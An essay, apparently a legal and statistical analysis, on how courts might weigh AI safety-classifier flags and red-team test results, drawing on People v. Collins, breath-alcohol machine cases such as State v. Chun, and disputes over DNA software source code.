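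The multiplication is valid only if the flags are independent, meaning that one false alarm doesn't change the chance of another. Flags on the same person rarely are. If the detector flagged a harmless user because she is writing a novel about suicide, it may flag her again next week because she will still be writing it. Suppose the detector flags half of its wrongly flagged users again the following week, along with 95% of the users it flagged correctly. The second flag then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9, and the two flags together give a probability of about 20%, compared with 92% if they were independent.

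Statisticians often handle repeated measurements with a design effect, which Kaur (2026) applies to safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The formula divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the correlation were 0.1, for example, 377 messages from one person would carry about as much information as 10 independent ones. This is a rough guide because the formula was designed for estimating averages, not for weighing evidence about an individual.

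Running the same classifier again adds even less evidence. When Na had the reasoning guard write new reasoning for the same texts, only 2.5% of its verdicts changed, so five matching verdicts from that guard would count for little more than one. Two different guards can also make the same mistakes. Na's guard and the reasoning guard were trained on the same 123,093 examples, so if those examples omit or mislabel some kind of text, both guards may misjudge it.

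A heavy user will also get false flags just by sending many messages. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would flag about 377 out of 37,700.

One misread phrase can't explain flags that continue for months and cover many different wordings. Such a run makes it likely that the user kept returning to the subject, but it doesn't establish whether he was writing about himself. A person could probably settle that by reading a few dozen of the messages. The order of the messages can matter too, because OpenAI says that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across messages, and that some become clear only over time. A series of middling scores might therefore be more worrying than a single high one.

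The best evidence would come from testing the run of flags as a whole. A company could sample users who each had more than 20 flags in a week, along with heavy users who had few flags, and have clinicians assess both groups' conversations. That would give a single likelihood ratio for "more than 20 flags in a week", without multiplying the ratios for individual flags.

### What a clean safety test proves

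Companies also use statistics to defend a product, citing a test that found no harmful responses. Kaur calculates how strong this evidence is when the test has 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench.

Zero failures in 520 independent trials shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A product at that limit would still give around 5,700 harmful replies per million prompts like those in the test.

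Suppose the dispute is whether a model's true rate of harmful responses is 0.1% or an acceptable 0.05%. A model with the higher rate has a 59.4% chance of passing all 520 trials, and the likelihood ratio of a clean result under the higher rate versus the lower one is 0.77. A juror who initially thought the two rates equally likely should therefore lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%. One harmful response in the same test would be stronger evidence than a clean result, because its likelihood ratio of 1.54 would raise that probability from 50% to about 61%.

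Clean tests are more informative about more common harms. If the choice is between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, passing all 520 trials multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by nearly 14. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass them all only once in about 200 attempts. A clean test is therefore good evidence against frequent failures but poor evidence against rare ones, which can still do a lot of harm when a company has hundreds of millions of users.

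All these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Test writers often produce many variations on one template, so the trials may not be independent. If the prompts came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the 520 prompts would provide only as much information as about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise to roughly 2%. Kaur also compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. That finding is a problem for a company that cites such a test in a case about a distressed teenager's long conversations. It doesn't show that the tests differ from deliberate attacks, because the queries came from ordinary use.

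A court should also check whether the test counted prompts or responses. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, as Kaur describes it, gave 4 harmful results among 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the report did not include the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, which is the number that matters to users because they receive responses.

Testing by skilled attackers can be much more informative per trial. Kaur gives an invented case in which a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If that campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert tries a hundred prompts, each building on the last. If a campaign would break safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure is no evidence of safety. A company that relies on such a test should show that the same attackers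 could break a model known to be unsafe.

### Can statistics alone support a verdict?

Lawyers argued about numbers like these long before chatbots existed, and the usual starting point is *People v. Collins* (1968), a Supreme Court of California case. In 1964 someone pushed a woman over in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Witnesses described a white woman with a blond ponytail who left in a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Malcolm and Janet Collins matched the description. The prosecutor asked a mathematics instructor to assume frequencies for six features, such as one in ten for a partly yellow car, and to multiply them. The result was 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted.

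The Supreme Court of California reversed Malcolm's conviction. The prosecutor had no evidence for any of the six frequencies and no proof that the features were independent. Men with beards and men with moustaches, for example, are overlapping groups. The court also had a broader objection. Even a correct figure would only have measured how rare such couples are, but the prosecutor had presented it as the chance that the defendants were innocent. Someone makes the same mistake if they conclude from a detector's 1% false positive rate that a flagged user has a 1% chance of being innocent.

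Bayes' rule shows how large the mistake can be. If any of 12 million couples could have committed the robbery, the prior odds against each are about 12 million to one, and a one-in-12-million match brings them only to even. The court's own calculation gave a chance of more than 40% that at least one other couple fitted the description. The statisticians Fairley and Mosteller later examined both the prosecutor's numbers and the court's model, which is sensitive to the number of couples assumed. With one million possible couples instead of 12 million, the 40% falls to about 4%. The court's figure was therefore a good rebuttal of the prosecutor's argument, but it was not an estimate of any actual probability.

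The court called mathematics "a veritable sorcerer in our computerized society" and feared that few jurors could resist giving a number too much weight. It still considered law and mathematics compatible, and it did not ban statistics. The same court, the Supreme Court of California, later dealt with multiplied probabilities in DNA cases, where scientists had population data to support them. In *People v. Soto*, it described its earlier approval of a version of this calculation that uses the figures most favourable to the accused within a scientifically based range. DNA programs now report likelihood ratios directly.

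Two years after *Collins*, Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley proposed that jurors use Bayes' rule. An expert would show how a statistic changes a range of starting probabilities, as the first table in this section does, and jurors would choose the row closest to their own starting estimate. Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor, attacked the idea in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). He argued that a number for one part of a case would lead jurors to neglect the parts that nobody can measure, such as whether someone planted the evidence. He also objected that asking jurors to estimate the probability of guilt before hearing all the evidence conflicts with the presumption of innocence. In his view, a system that openly accepts a set rate of wrongful convictions also loses moral authority.

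Finkelstein and Fairley answered that jurors will weigh statistical evidence whether or not anyone helps them, and may weigh it badly without help. On safety scores, I think their argument is stronger. A juror who hears "0.9" with no explanation will probably take it to mean 90%, and the table corrects that misreading. Tribe's objections about guilt have less force in civil suits for damages, which make up most of the current disputes. His worry that numbers will crowd out other evidence remains serious, because a column of scores could distract a jury from the messages themselves.

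Statistical evidence raises another problem even if jurors do the arithmetic perfectly. Tribe discussed a blue bus that injures someone in a town where one company runs four-fifths of the blue buses. The company seems to have an 80% chance of being responsible, well above the civil standard of more probable than not, yet most people think it should not lose on that evidence alone. The detector with 99.9% specificity raises the same problem. A user it flags has a 57% chance of being at risk, which also meets the standard, but if a court treated that as enough, 43 of every 100 such findings would be wrong. If the user belonged to a group with a base rate of 1%, the chance would be 90%, so two people who had written identical messages could get different verdicts because of what other people in their groups had written.

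The philosophers David Enoch and Levi Spectre and the legal scholar Talia Fisher offered one explanation in 2012. The company's share of buses would be the same whether or not its bus was the one involved, so the evidence doesn't depend on the fact in dispute. An eyewitness, even an unreliable one, would probably have said something different if the facts had been different. A safety flag falls between the two. It depends on what this user wrote, which makes it more like the eyewitness's testimony. But a novelist and a person in despair can write the same sentence, and the detector then has only the base rate for telling them apart.

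Tribe had a more practical explanation. If a plaintiff offers only the market share and can't explain why, a sensible juror may suspect that better evidence exists and favors the defendant. The actual probability could then be below 50%, despite the 80% market share. The same reasoning applies to classifier scores. Whoever has the score usually has the conversation too, so a party that offers the score but withholds the messages gives the jury a reason to doubt the score.

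## What have courts required of breath-alcohol machines?

Many American states make it an offence to drive with 0.08% or more alcohol in the blood, even if the driver seems sober, so a single breath-machine reading can decide a case. Judges have spent decades working out what a prosecutor must first show about the machine. Some of these requirements would also suit safety classifiers.

### From breath to blood

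A driver blows into a breath-alcohol machine, which measures the alcohol in the last part of the breath, from deep in the lungs. In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al*, Hoens (2008) explained for the New Jersey Supreme Court that one model, the Alcotest 7110, measures this alcohol in two ways. It passes infrared energy through the breath and measures how much the alcohol absorbs. It also draws a small part of the sample into a fuel cell, where the alcohol oxidises and produces an electric current.

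The driver blows twice, which gives four readings. The machine prints all four to three decimal places, then reports the lowest as the result and drops the third decimal, so 0.089 becomes 0.08. Before and after the driver's breaths, the machine tests itself on vapour with a known concentration of 0.10%. The test continues only if that reading is between 0.095% and 0.105%.

The machine measures alcohol in breath, but New Jersey's law concerns alcohol in blood. The machine converts between them using a fixed ratio, in which 2,100 millilitres of breath hold as much alcohol as 1 millilitre of blood. The true ratio varies between people, and over time in the same person, because it depends on factors such as body temperature, breathing pattern, sex, illness and the share of red cells in the blood.

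Breath-alcohol machines assume a blood-to-breath alcohol ratio of 2,100 to 1. Most of the studies discussed in the California Supreme Court's *People v. Vangelder* (2013) found an average ratio near 2,300 to 1, so the assumed ratio favours most drivers. A person with an average ratio and a true blood-alcohol level of 0.080% would get a reading of about 0.073%. For a few people, estimated at 0.3% of the population in one case and 2.3% in another, the reading is too high. Someone with an extreme ratio of 1,100 to 1 would get a reading of 0.095% with only 0.05% in the blood.

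### When the reading is the offence

Drivers used this variation as a defence, and trials in California became slow and expensive as experts disputed it. In 1976, two scientists, Mason and Dubowski, had proposed writing the law in terms of breath alcohol, without converting to blood alcohol. California did so in 1990. Its statute now forbids driving with 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood or per 210 litres of breath. Since 210 litres is 2,100 times 100 millilitres, the assumed ratio became part of the definition of the crime.

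After that, a breath reading of 0.08 was itself the offence, not just evidence of it, so a driver could no longer answer the charge by showing that his own ratio was unusual. The state's highest court ruled this way in 1994. In 2009 it allowed evidence of an unusual ratio on the separate charge of driving under the influence, because on that charge the reading only supports a presumption about alcohol in the blood.

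Terry Vangelder challenged breath-alcohol machines more broadly. A patrol officer caught him driving at more than 125 miles an hour in 2007. He showed few signs of drunkenness, but a machine at the jail twice read 0.08. His expert, the physiologist Michael Hlastala, argued that all such machines are unreliable even when they work perfectly, because inhaled air picks up alcohol from the lining of the airways before it reaches the deep lungs. The trial judge cut this testimony short. The jury convicted Vangelder based on the reading but could not agree on whether he had been under the influence.

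The California Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that "breath" in the statute means the air a person exhales into a properly working machine, and that the legislature had adopted a federal list of approved models. An expert could not invite a jury to overrule those choices. Drivers may still argue that the particular machine was faulty, badly calibrated or used incorrectly.

This was an easy case because a blood test 15 minutes after the first jail reading gave 0.088 and 0.087. But the reasoning seems to apply equally to a driver with a very low ratio, whose reading really was too high. The court said such drivers can insist on a blood test instead.

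### The code review in *State v. Chun*

New Jersey still defined the offence by the alcohol level in a driver's blood, so its courts had to decide whether the breath machine was reliable. Twenty drivers challenged the machine, the Alcotest, and the state Supreme Court sent the question to a retired judge, Michael Patrick King. The manufacturer, Draeger, refused to disclose the source code, the program as its engineers wrote it. King therefore relied on "black box" testing, in which a tester gives the machine samples of known alcohol concentration and checks its readings. In February 2007, after four months of testimony, he found the machine reliable.

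Hoens saw considerable force in this method, because if a machine always gives the right answer, it may hardly matter how. But Draeger then joined the case, and the court sent it back to King so that each side could hire a software firm to examine the code. That second round of hearings revealed several things that the black-box tests had not:

- When the first two breaths disagree too much, the machine asks for a third, which makes six readings. The program had room for only four. The overflow altered the second fuel-cell reading, and if that was the lowest of the six, the machine overlooked it and reported the next lowest.
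- An ageing fuel cell reads low. To compensate, the program could raise the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading, although Draeger had described the two measurements as "completely independent".
- The version in use had a safety feature switched off. The feature would have shut the machine down after a catastrophic error.

Neither side's software expert noticed the fuel-cell adjustment when reading the code. Brian Shaffer, a Draeger programmer, disclosed it under questioning near the end of his testimony.

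The drivers' expert also alleged thousands of programming errors, but the court dismissed these as matters of style or theory and concluded that only the overflow could produce a wrong result. The court did not have to discard the affected tests, because each printout showed all six readings and a formula could recover the right answer from them.

The state had also doubled the permitted disagreement between readings. The court restored the tighter limit, under which every reading must be within 0.005 percentage points of the mean or within 5% of it, whichever range is wider. In one of the court's worked examples, a driver's readings are 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084. The mean is 0.086 and the permitted range is 0.081 to 0.091, so the 0.080 reading makes the test invalid. Under the doubled range, the machine would have accepted these readings and reported 0.08, the legal limit, without requiring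 a third breath.

In March 2008 the court ruled the Alcotest generally reliable and admitted its results on conditions. In pending cases, the state had to recheck the printouts by hand, and no result outside the tighter limit could prove the offence. For the future, the court required:

- software that only the manufacturer can alter, with the version number on every printout;
- public notice of each revision, specific enough to identify what would change;
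- calibration every six months instead of once a year;
- disclosure of twelve documents about the machine's testing and calibration in every case, with the operator available to testify;
- training from Draeger for defence lawyers and their experts, at a reasonable cost.

Five years later, lawyers for 20 drivers argued that the state had never revised the software as ordered. The court rejected their challenge and found both the test and the state's database of results acceptable, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013).

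### A skipped step and a hidden record

A sound machine still depends on the people who maintain it. To calibrate an Alcotest, a New Jersey police coordinator heats solutions of known alcohol content to 34°C and checks the temperature with a thermometer whose accuracy is traceable to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. Prosecutors charged one coordinator, Marc Dennis, with skipping the thermometer check and certifying that he had followed the procedure. The allegation concerned three machines, but the machines he had calibrated over several years had tested 20,667 people. In *State v. Eileen Cassidy*, Timpone (2018) had to decide how a missed check would affect such results.

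An expert testified that an undetected error of one degree would shift the machine's readings by 7%, enough to turn a true 0.075 into about 0.080. (The opinion gives 0.082, which would take a shift of about 9%.) The state replied that the check with an outside thermometer was redundant, because two other temperature probes would catch the error and ten things would have to go wrong at once for it to be missed. The retired judge who heard the evidence found that three fairly minor errors would be enough. Draeger had also made and calibrated both probes, so one mistake in its laboratory could pass through every remaining check. Thomas Brettell, the scientist who designed the procedure, had added the outside thermometer for that reason.

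The court objected mainly that nobody knew how large the error might be. Every measurement has some uncertainty, which scientists can allow for if they know its size. They did not know it for machines calibrated without the thermometer, so the court ruled that results from those machines are inadmissible. It vacated the conviction of Eileen Cassidy, who had pleaded guilty because of her reading and had since died. It also recommended that coordinators record the thermometer readings in future. Such a record might have helped to separate the reliable tests from the doubtful ones.

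The Massachusetts state police Office of Alcohol Testing violated court orders by withholding records of failed calibrations, and it claimed a much lower failure rate than the true one, according to Criminal Legal News' *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Casts Nearly 30,000 DUI Convictions in Doubt*. Lindsay Hallinan took a test on a later model, the Alcotest 9510, in 2013. Her reading was 0.23, and her lawyer told her the case was unwinnable, so she admitted to facts sufficient for a guilty finding, as Gaziano recounts in *Commonwealth v. Hallinan*.

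In 2023 the state's highest court allowed her to withdraw that admission. Tens of thousands of other defendants can now rely on a presumption of egregious government misconduct, according to the Boston Bar Association's *Breath Test Litigation Update*. But each must also show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty had they known of the misconduct. Some fail, including a driver who had pleaded guilty in 2017 and invoked the ruling in the Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Commonwealth vs. D.H* (2025).

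A calibration error would have to be enormous to turn a legal level into 0.23. But defendants do not have to prove that a reading was wrong to get the remedy, because the laboratory had deprived them of the information they needed to challenge it. Under its *Discovery Materials Policy for the Office of Alcohol Testing*, the Massachusetts State Police Crime Laboratory now uploads certification documents and repair records to an online portal.

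### How certain is a reading near the limit?

Even a well-kept machine makes small random errors. Scientists describe their typical size with a figure called the standard uncertainty. Suppose a machine reads 0.082 with a standard uncertainty of 0.003. The limit of 0.080 is then two-thirds of a standard uncertainty below the reading. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, and nothing else is known about the driver, there is about a 75% chance that the true value exceeds the limit. The chance rises quickly with the reading:

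| Reading | Chance that the true value exceeds 0.080 |
|---|---|
| 0.080 | 50% |
| 0.082 | 75% |
| 0.085 | 95% |
| 0.090 | over 99.9% |

A 75% chance that a driver was over the limit would meet the civil standard of proof, but it is hard to reconcile with proof beyond reasonable doubt, since one in four drivers with that reading would be under the limit.

The table also assumes that the machine has no bias, meaning that it does not consistently read high or low. If it reads 3% high, the corrected figure is 0.0796 and the chance of exceeding the limit falls from 75% to about 45%. Washington State allowed machines with a bias of up to 5% in either direction, and its laboratory corrected for this only when a defendant or defence lawyer asked.

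In 2008, three district court judges in King County, which includes Seattle, suppressed breath-alcohol results across the county because the state laboratory's work was unreliable. They lifted that order in September 2010, after the laboratory had reorganised, but the King County District Court's *Order Suppressing Defendant's Breath-Alcohol Measurements* required prosecutors to supply an uncertainty range with every reading, both before and at trial. The judges found that without the range, even an expert might not be able to interpret a particular reading properly. The laboratory already knew how to calculate the range and had done so about 650 times in under a year, while police carried out 25,000 to 30,000 tests.

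A higher court reversed the rule, and in July 2013 the state Court of Appeals agreed with the reversal. Appelwick (2013) reasoned in *State of Washington v. King County District Court West Division* that a reading from a properly checked machine is still the best estimate of the driver's level, and that forensic toxicologists generally accepted readings without a range. Uncertainty therefore affects the weight of a reading, not its admissibility, and the driver has to raise it. By then the laboratory was calculating and publishing ranges for all its machines.

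An example in that opinion shows how asking for the range can help a driver. Two readings average 0.1505, just above a second legal threshold of 0.15, and the 99% range runs from 0.1387 to 0.1608. The middle of that range is slightly below 0.15, so if the errors are symmetrical, the driver was slightly more likely to be under the threshold than over it.

The range matters a great deal when the reading is 0.082, and a driver without a lawyer is unlikely to know that the range exists. It hardly matters when the reading is 0.23, so the King County rule would have been easier to defend if it had covered only readings near a limit.

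### Which safeguards suit a safety classifier?

Appelwick contrasted breath readings with DNA matches. Washington courts exclude a DNA match unless an expert also estimates how often such a match would occur by chance, because the match is meaningless without that figure. A safety score is usually closer to a DNA match than to a breath reading, because a score of 0.62 is not usable without the classifier's error rates or calibration, while a breath reading of 0.082 is a usable estimate of a physical quantity even without a range. The case for requiring whoever offers a safety score to supply those figures is therefore stronger than the case for requiring a range with a breath reading.

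The New Jersey court could correct the overflow error long after the tests because every printout held all the readings. A company could easily keep similarly full logs for its classifier by recording the exact text scored, the score in every category, the threshold, the time and the model version. If it keeps only the flag, nobody can later work out what a different threshold would have produced.

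Version records matter even more for a classifier than for an Alcotest, because a company can replace an online model overnight. A version number is of little use if the model no longer exists by the time of trial, so the company would also have to keep a working copy. Because the text of a message survives, an expert could use that copy to score it again, check the logged figure and see how much small changes in wording affect it. Breath testing doesn't allow this, since nobody can go back and collect the third breath samples that New Jersey's doubled tolerance prevented.

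Periodic checks would also help. Just as the Alcotest tests itself on a known vapour, a company could run its classifier on a fixed set of labelled messages every day and after every update. A sudden change in the results would reveal a fault. *Cassidy* supports having someone outside the company choose some of those messages, and *Hallinan* supports disclosing failed checks as well as successful ones.

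These checks would prove less about a classifier, however, because it has no equivalent of the 0.10% solution. A chemist can mix a solution to a known strength and trace that strength to a national standard, but no such standard exists for real intent to self-harm, which people have to judge. Alcohol concentration also varies smoothly, so a machine that reads 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 correctly will almost certainly read 0.12 correctly. A classifier that handles a thousand test messages well may still fail on the next one, perhaps because that message contains slang the others didn't.

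An uncertainty range would not transfer well to classifier scores either. Repeated runs of a classifier on the same message usually give nearly the same score, so a range based on them would be very narrow even if the score were badly wrong. The classifier's calibration on similar messages would be a better guide to the score's accuracy.

Reading a classifier's source code would also reveal less than reading the Alcotest's did. That review exposed the overflow error because engineers had written out the machine's calculations step by step. A classifier's behaviour depends mostly on numerical weights learned from examples, which nobody can check by reading them. The ordinary software around the model is still worth inspecting, since it may cut long messages short, apply the wrong threshold or lose a flag. Parties have separately disputed access to secret code in cases involving DNA software.

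In breath testing, the low assumed ratio, the choice of the lowest reading and the dropped decimal all favour the driver, which suits a criminal trial. Lowering a classifier's scores in the same way would protect a user whom the company might report to the police, but it would also make the classifier miss more people in danger and help companies that cite low scores in their defence.

California courts could exclude general challenges to breath testing because the legislature had defined the offence by the reading itself and had adopted a federal system for approving machines. The ChatGPT lawsuits involve no law that defines danger to a user as a score, so either side can still argue that a classifier measures the wrong thing. That argument would be much harder to make if a legislature required companies to act whenever a score passed a stated threshold. The dispute would probably shift,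 as it did in California, to whether the particular system was working properly at the time.

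## What did disputes over DNA software decide about secret code?

Draeger had to let outside experts read the code of its breath-alcohol machine. The company behind one leading DNA program has fought similar requests for more than a decade, and American courts disagree about when a defendant is entitled to access. The DNA program interprets samples that contain several people's DNA, such as a swab from a gun. Like a safety classifier, it turns messy data into a number that jurors cannot check.

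### From a mixed sample to a likelihood ratio

A forensic laboratory examines places on the genome, called loci, where people differ. At each locus a person has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent. The equipment plots each allele as a peak, and a taller peak indicates more DNA. If only one person left the sample, each locus has at most two peaks, and an analyst can compare them directly with a suspect's.

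Mixtures are much harder. Three people can leave up to six alleles at one locus, but they may share some of them, and a very small sample may lose some or pick up stray ones through contamination. Probabilistic genotyping programs estimate what such a mixture contains. The best known are TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, from a New Zealand government institute. They work roughly as follows:

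1. An analyst enters the laboratory's data and assumes a number of contributors.
2. The program tries a very large number of combinations of genotypes (here, pairs of alleles) and amounts of DNA, and calculates how well each would explain the peaks.
3. From these trials it estimates how probable each genotype is for each contributor.
4. It compares the suspect's genotype with those probabilities and with how common that genotype is in the population.

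Suppose the program gives a 60% probability that one contributor has the suspect's pair of alleles at a locus, and 5% of the population has that pair. The likelihood ratio for that locus is 60 divided by 5, or 12. If 15 independent loci each gave a ratio of 12, the combined ratio would be 12 to the power of 15, or about 15 quadrillion.

In *United States v. Gissantaner*, Sutton (2021) correctly explained a likelihood ratio for the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. A ratio of 49 million meant that the DNA profile from a gun was 49 million times more likely if Daniel Gissantaner was a donor than if he was not. Other judges have mistaken the ratio for the odds that the defendant was a donor. In *People v Wakefield*, DiFiore (2022) wrote for New York's highest court that the defendant was 5.88 billion times more likely than an unrelated person to be a donor. That would be true only if the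 two had been equally likely to be donors before the test, which depends on the other evidence.

The ratio also doesn't show how the DNA got there. Gissantaner contributed 8 or 9 cells, and Sutton pointed out that they could have reached his roommate's gun through a handshake.

### No right answer to check against

A laboratory can mix DNA from known volunteers, so it knows who should match. It doesn't know what the ratio should be, because that depends on modelling choices, such as how often alleles go missing. Slides by Cybergenetics (2022) compare nine methods on the data from one California murder case, *People v. Chubbs*. I have converted the figures from logarithms:

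| Method | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| mCPI | 10,000 |
| CPI | 4.8 billion |
| LRmix | 5.4 billion |
| Lab Retriever | 1.6 trillion |
| likeLTD, version 4 | 720 trillion |
| STRmix | 25 quadrillion |
| EuroForMix | 95 quadrillion |
| likeLTD, version 6 | 1.2 quintillion |
| TrueAllele | 1.6 quintillion |

All nine ratios point towards the defendant, Martell Chubbs, but the highest is about 160 trillion times the lowest. Much of the spread arises because the older methods ignore peak heights. Even two versions of likeLTD differ by a factor of about 1,700.

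These differences matter only in some cases. If the other evidence put the odds at a million to one against a suspect having contributed DNA, a ratio of 10,000 would raise the probability that he was a contributor to only 1%. Any of the four highest ratios would make it almost certain that he was, so a dispute about which of those four is right would hardly affect the verdict.

Programs can also disagree about whether a sample incriminates someone. Prosecutors in northern New York charged Nick Hillary with the 2011 killing of a 12-year-old boy. TrueAllele found no statistical support for a match between Hillary and DNA from under the boy's fingernail, while STRmix gave a ratio that pointed to Hillary. In 2016 the judge excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory had not validated the program for its own use, and later acquitted Hillary. Cybergenetics credits TrueAllele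 with helping to win the acquittal. The disagreement was a good reason to distrust the STRmix figure, but it did not prove TrueAllele right, because a program can also give an inconclusive result when it extracts too little from the data.

### Chubbs, Wakefield and Pickett

Chubbs faced trial for a 1977 murder. His lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code, and the trial judge ordered Cybergenetics to disclose it under protective measures, according to Midpage's *People v. Chubbs*. In January 2015 a California appeals court overturned the order. It accepted that the code was a trade secret and ruled that Chubbs had to show specifically why he needed it, and that he had not. He pleaded no contest the following year. In 2018 another California appeals court overturned an order to produce STRmix's code and its developer's internal validation studies, according to Justia's *California v. Superior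 Court (Dominguez)* (2018).

John Wakefield's case shows how much a DNA result can depend on the software. Prosecutors accused him of strangling a man with an amplifier cord. For DNA on the back of the victim's collar, the police laboratory's method gave a 1 in 1,088 chance that an unrelated person would fit. TrueAllele gave a ratio of 170 quintillion. New York's highest court upheld his conviction in 2022 and ruled that he had no right to the code. Prosecutors did not possess it, the state's old disclosure law did not cover it, and about 25 validation studies supported the program. Wakefield had argued that the code was his true accuser. The court replied that nobody can cross-examine code, but his lawyers could question Mark Perlin, who founded Cybergenetics and led TrueAllele's development.

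Judge Jenny Rivera agreed with the result only because the other evidence was overwhelming. She thought the trial judge should not have admitted TrueAllele's results when outside experts could not examine the code. She also noted Perlin's testimony that his team "made no effort to preserve" earlier versions.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), by contrast, the New Jersey Appellate Division gave the defendant access, under a protective order, to TrueAllele's code and related records, including bug reports, test documents and logs of changes. In 2017 police officers had seen two men fire into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person, and TrueAllele later linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask found along his escape route. A defendant who wants such access must first show a particular need for it. The judge then considers how well experts support the request, how specific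 it is, how to protect the company's secrets and anything else unique to the case.

These courts disagreed less than it appears, because all three wanted a specific reason for the request. Pickett supplied the most detailed one. His expert, Nathaniel Adams, had already reviewed the code of two other DNA programs and wrote a 24-page declaration explaining what he needed. Wakefield called no expert at his admissibility hearing. The courts did disagree about what the hearing was for. New York's court asked whether scientists accepted the method, while New Jersey's also asked whether the code carried it out correctly, which published articles about the method cannot show.

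The terms of access mattered too. Cybergenetics had offered to let Pickett's expert view the code under supervision and on camera, taking notes only by hand, with an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. Adams objected that he could not run the code. Perlin estimated that reading all 170,000 lines, at ten lines an hour, would take eight and a half years. He gave this as a reason not to read the code, but it is also a good argument against limiting inspection to reading and handwritten notes.

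### What outside reviewers have found

The Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) is the strongest example in favor of code access. New York City's medical examiner developed it and used it in thousands of prosecutions. A federal judge ordered the city to produce the code, and Adams found that the code did not match the published method. When certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97, the program dropped a locus from the calculation with no warning to the user.

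Dropping a locus can greatly change the combined ratio. If three loci have ratios of 10, 20 and 0.1, dropping the third, which favors the suspect, raises the combined ratio from 20 to 200. Dropping a locus that incriminates the suspect would lower the ratio, but the computer scientists Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews told the *Pickett* court that the hidden function tended to overstate guilt. The city had validated FST but may have added the function afterwards, so validating the version in use might also have caught the problem. The city stopped using FST, although a federal appeals court still ruled in 2020 that scientists generally accepted it.

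The evidence from STRmix is much less clear. In 2015 authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a coding fault had affected 60 criminal cases. Heimdahl and Matthews said that 24 of these needed new likelihood ratios, but according to a newspaper report the court cited, the old and new ratios appeared to be the same. The New Jersey judges credited a forced review of the code with finding STRmix's errors, but later in the same opinion they accepted that testing had found errors first.

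Adams says his 2015 review of STRmix found problems he could not have learned about any other way. In their reply to the ruling, the developers say that outsiders have inspected the code three times and never found a fault that affected its performance (STRmix, 2021). They also acknowledge that the code had some faults, so reading code is not a reliable way to find every error.

Outside experts have now seen TrueAllele's code as well. Three weeks after *Pickett*, a federal judge in the Western District of Pennsylvania followed that decision in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021). According to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), Heimdahl and Matthews had told the judge to expect six flaws per 1,000 lines of code, which would mean about 1,000 flaws in TrueAllele. Ellis pleaded guilty, so no trial tested what the experts found.

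One of them later testified for another defendant, Hunter Anderson. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Bove (2026) noted that this expert identified no specific fault from the Ellis review, and that Anderson's lawyers never asked for permission to reveal one. This is some evidence that TrueAllele has no glaring error, but it is fairly weak because the expert had wanted more access than he received.

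### How courts treated error rates and validation

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed forensic methods and called probabilistic genotyping promising but not yet sufficiently validated, as Prison Legal News' *Defense Attorneys Seek Access to DNA Matching Software's Source Code* reports. PCAST wanted scientists independent of the developers to test both the method and the software. For three-person mixtures, it found adequate support for the method only where the smaller contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA.

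Gissantaner's sample was outside that range, since he supplied an estimated 7% of a three-person mixture. The Sixth Circuit still ruled the STRmix result admissible in 2021. By then the Michigan police laboratory had tested mixtures in which one person supplied as little as 3.2% of the DNA. It had not reported its false positive rates for mixtures like Gissantaner's, but the court treated that omission as a matter for cross-examination. I find this the weakest part of the ruling, because the error rate on similar samples is the most useful figure a jury could have.

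Sutton relied instead on a study that compared mixtures with the DNA of 300,000 people who had not contributed to them. STRmix excluded 99.1% of these people. It gave the other 0.9%, or about 2,700 people, ratios that wrongly suggested they had contributed, though most of the ratios were low.

A study like this can also check large ratios, up to a point. If a program's ratios are sound, a person who did not contribute to the sample should get a ratio of 1,000 or more at most once in 1,000 comparisons, and a ratio of a million or more at most once in a million. Testing 300,000 people can show whether ratios in the thousands are too common among non-contributors. The test is much less informative about a ratio of 49 million, because a program that produced such ratios ten times too often would probably still not produce one in the test.

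The same limit applies to the error rates in Anderson's case. TrueAllele gave a ratio of 11.5 trillion for DNA on a gun. One study had found an overall false positive rate of 1 in 20,000, but the government's expert estimated the chance of error at this ratio to be about 1 in 146 trillion. With only about 8 billion people to compare, nobody could have counted errors that rare, so the figure must come from a statistical model. A flaw in the model could make both the ratio and its error rate wrong. Even if the ratio were a million times too high, though, it would still be strong evidence.

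Anderson wanted TrueAllele's source code, but the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled in March 2026 that he did not need it. His lawyers had the published algorithm, a log of changes to the code, a computer running the program and about 27,000 DNA profiles to test. Five other programs had produced similar ratios. Bove wrote that "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device" and that other rules govern what prosecutors must disclose. The court also rejected the argument that computer scientists had to accept the program, saying the relevant experts were those in forensic DNA identification. In *Pickett*, by contrast, acceptance among computer scientists was the main issue.

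The courts also disagree about how independent the validation has to be. Perlin wrote or helped with all seven peer-reviewed TrueAllele studies that the *Pickett* judges examined. The judges considered this a serious weakness, whereas the Third and Sixth Circuits thought anonymous peer review was enough. Peer reviewers can spot a badly designed study, but they rarely rerun the software.

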